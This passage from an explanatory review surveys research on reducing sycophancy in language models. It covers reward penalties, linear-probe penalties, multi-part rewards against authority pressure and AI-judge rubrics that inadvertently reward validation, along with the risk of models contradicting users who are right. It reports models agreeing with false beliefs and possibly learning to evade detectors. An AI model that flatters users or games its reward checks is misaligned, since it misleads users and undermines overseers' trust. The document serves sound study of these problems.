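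Even the right penalty only stops training from increasing the model's agreement with false beliefs. A model that agreed with a false belief 40% of the time before training would still do so afterward. Lowering that rate takes a larger penalty, which moves the model further from the one that ordinary training would produce. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

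The method depends on a detector that can tell when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. This is difficult because people often imply their beliefs, and an answer can support a belief by selecting favourable facts. Strong training will also tend to produce answers that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues proved the penalty's properties only for an ideal version of RLHF with a perfect detector, and they did not train a model with it.

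### Tests of rewards that discourage agreement

Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a simpler penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a small classifier, on a reward model's internal activity to score how sycophantic an answer was, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward.

A language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, for users who said they liked or disliked the poem. When the comments were ranked by the ordinary reward, the top one followed the user's opinion more closely as the number of comments grew, but adding the penalty reversed this trend.

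The quality of a poem is a matter of taste, so this doesn't show that the probe can recognise agreement with a false belief. The experiment also selected from finished comments and did not train the language model, so the model had no chance to learn to evade the probe. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be unreliable in new situations.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models with a reward made of five parts. Each of their 800 sets of prompts combined one question with two opposing bodies of evidence. A claimed authority then pressed the model to accept one of the two positions. The reward favoured answers that

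- stayed close to what the model had said without the pressure;
- followed the evidence in the prompt;
- took a clear position when the evidence contradicted the authority;
- were correct, in mathematics and physics.

The fifth part penalized hedging or repeating the authority's opinion. The scores came from a program that checks whether one text supports or contradicts another, so no rater was involved.

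Removing one part of the reward at a time mostly worsened the behaviour that part was meant to control. For example, without the agreement penalty, the score for hedging and repeating the opinion rose from 0 to 0.29, while the other measures barely changed. This is good evidence that a single reward for general quality can hide separate problems.

Mohsin and colleagues also tested five small models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, a form of pressure the models hadn't been trained on. The models went along with the wrong answer 69% to 80% of the time before training and 53% to 64% afterwards. The improvement is substantial, but they still accepted most of the wrong suggestions. On the ELEPHANT test, excessive validation and indirectness fell by 11 to 18 points. The models got no better at questioning a user's framing or moral position, so learning to resist an authority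 evidently doesn't teach a model to question the premise of a request.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

Using an AI judge removes most of the audiences a human rater has, because the judge has no job to lose or colleagues to impress. The client's wishes can still affect the ratings, since somebody has to write the judge's instructions. Coyne notes that a company that chooses the judge's principles is extending its own judgment, and that a representative group of citizens could choose them instead.

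Such instructions can themselves encourage agreement. In one experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores. They picked 20 values from a list of 3,602, and a language model wrote two rubrics, or sets of scoring rules, for each value, one promoting it and one promoting its opposite. The request for the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views.

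After 1,000 training steps, models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew steadily, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so longer training might have widened it further.

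The researchers chose these values to produce an effect. When they tried 20 values at random, some differences were positive and others negative. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meaning rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not that a typical one does. Compared with a neutral judge, promoting the selected values raised inappropriate agreement by only about two points.

A rubric is easier to inspect than a rater's motives. Before training begins, a developer can have an AI judge use the rubric to score pairs of answers to mistaken users, and rewrite the rubric if the answers that agree with the user score higher. The same test would be slower and more expensive with human raters, who would also have to follow the new instructions consistently.

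### Rejecting users who are right

Discouraging agreement can produce the opposite error, in which a model contradicts users who are right. Raters could also cause this error if they learn that the client dislikes flattery, because they may choose whichever answer sounds more independent, still to please the client. InstructGPT's excessive hedging may be a similar case of instructions overshooting.

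A badly aimed penalty could also make a model agree less often with users who are right. Suppose a model agrees with correct users 90% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing and disagreeing answers equally. If the developer mistakenly penalizes agreement by 0.4 on these prompts and trains at strength 5, the model will agree with correct users only 55% of the time. Shapira and colleagues avoid this in theory by applying the penalty only when the user's belief is false, but a real detector will sometimes mistake a true belief for a false one.

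Mohsin and colleagues tried to keep models from becoming stubborn by changing the evidence. When the evidence supports the user, the model gets a higher reward for agreeing, so it doesn't score well just by being stubborn. But their agreement penalty still applies in those cases, and the other parts of the reward have to outweigh it. They also report that initial training on example answers made the models much less responsive to evidence, until the main training reversed this. The size of that drop is uncertain because they report negative values for a measure that can't be negative as they define it.

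Many tests of sycophancy would miss this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main measure does not count disputing a valid claim as a failure, so a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. The table uses invented figures to show why this matters, assuming that 80% of users are right.

| Model | Agrees with mistaken users | Agrees with correct users | Gives the right verdict overall |
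|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40% | 90% | 84% |
| After a well-aimed change | 20% | 88% | 86% |
| After an indiscriminate change | 10% | 60% | 66% |

A developer who measured only agreement with mistaken users would choose the indiscriminate change, even though it roughly doubles how often the model is wrong. Checks on raters can have the same problem. If every test item features a mistaken user, raters can pass by always choosing the answer that disagrees with the user.
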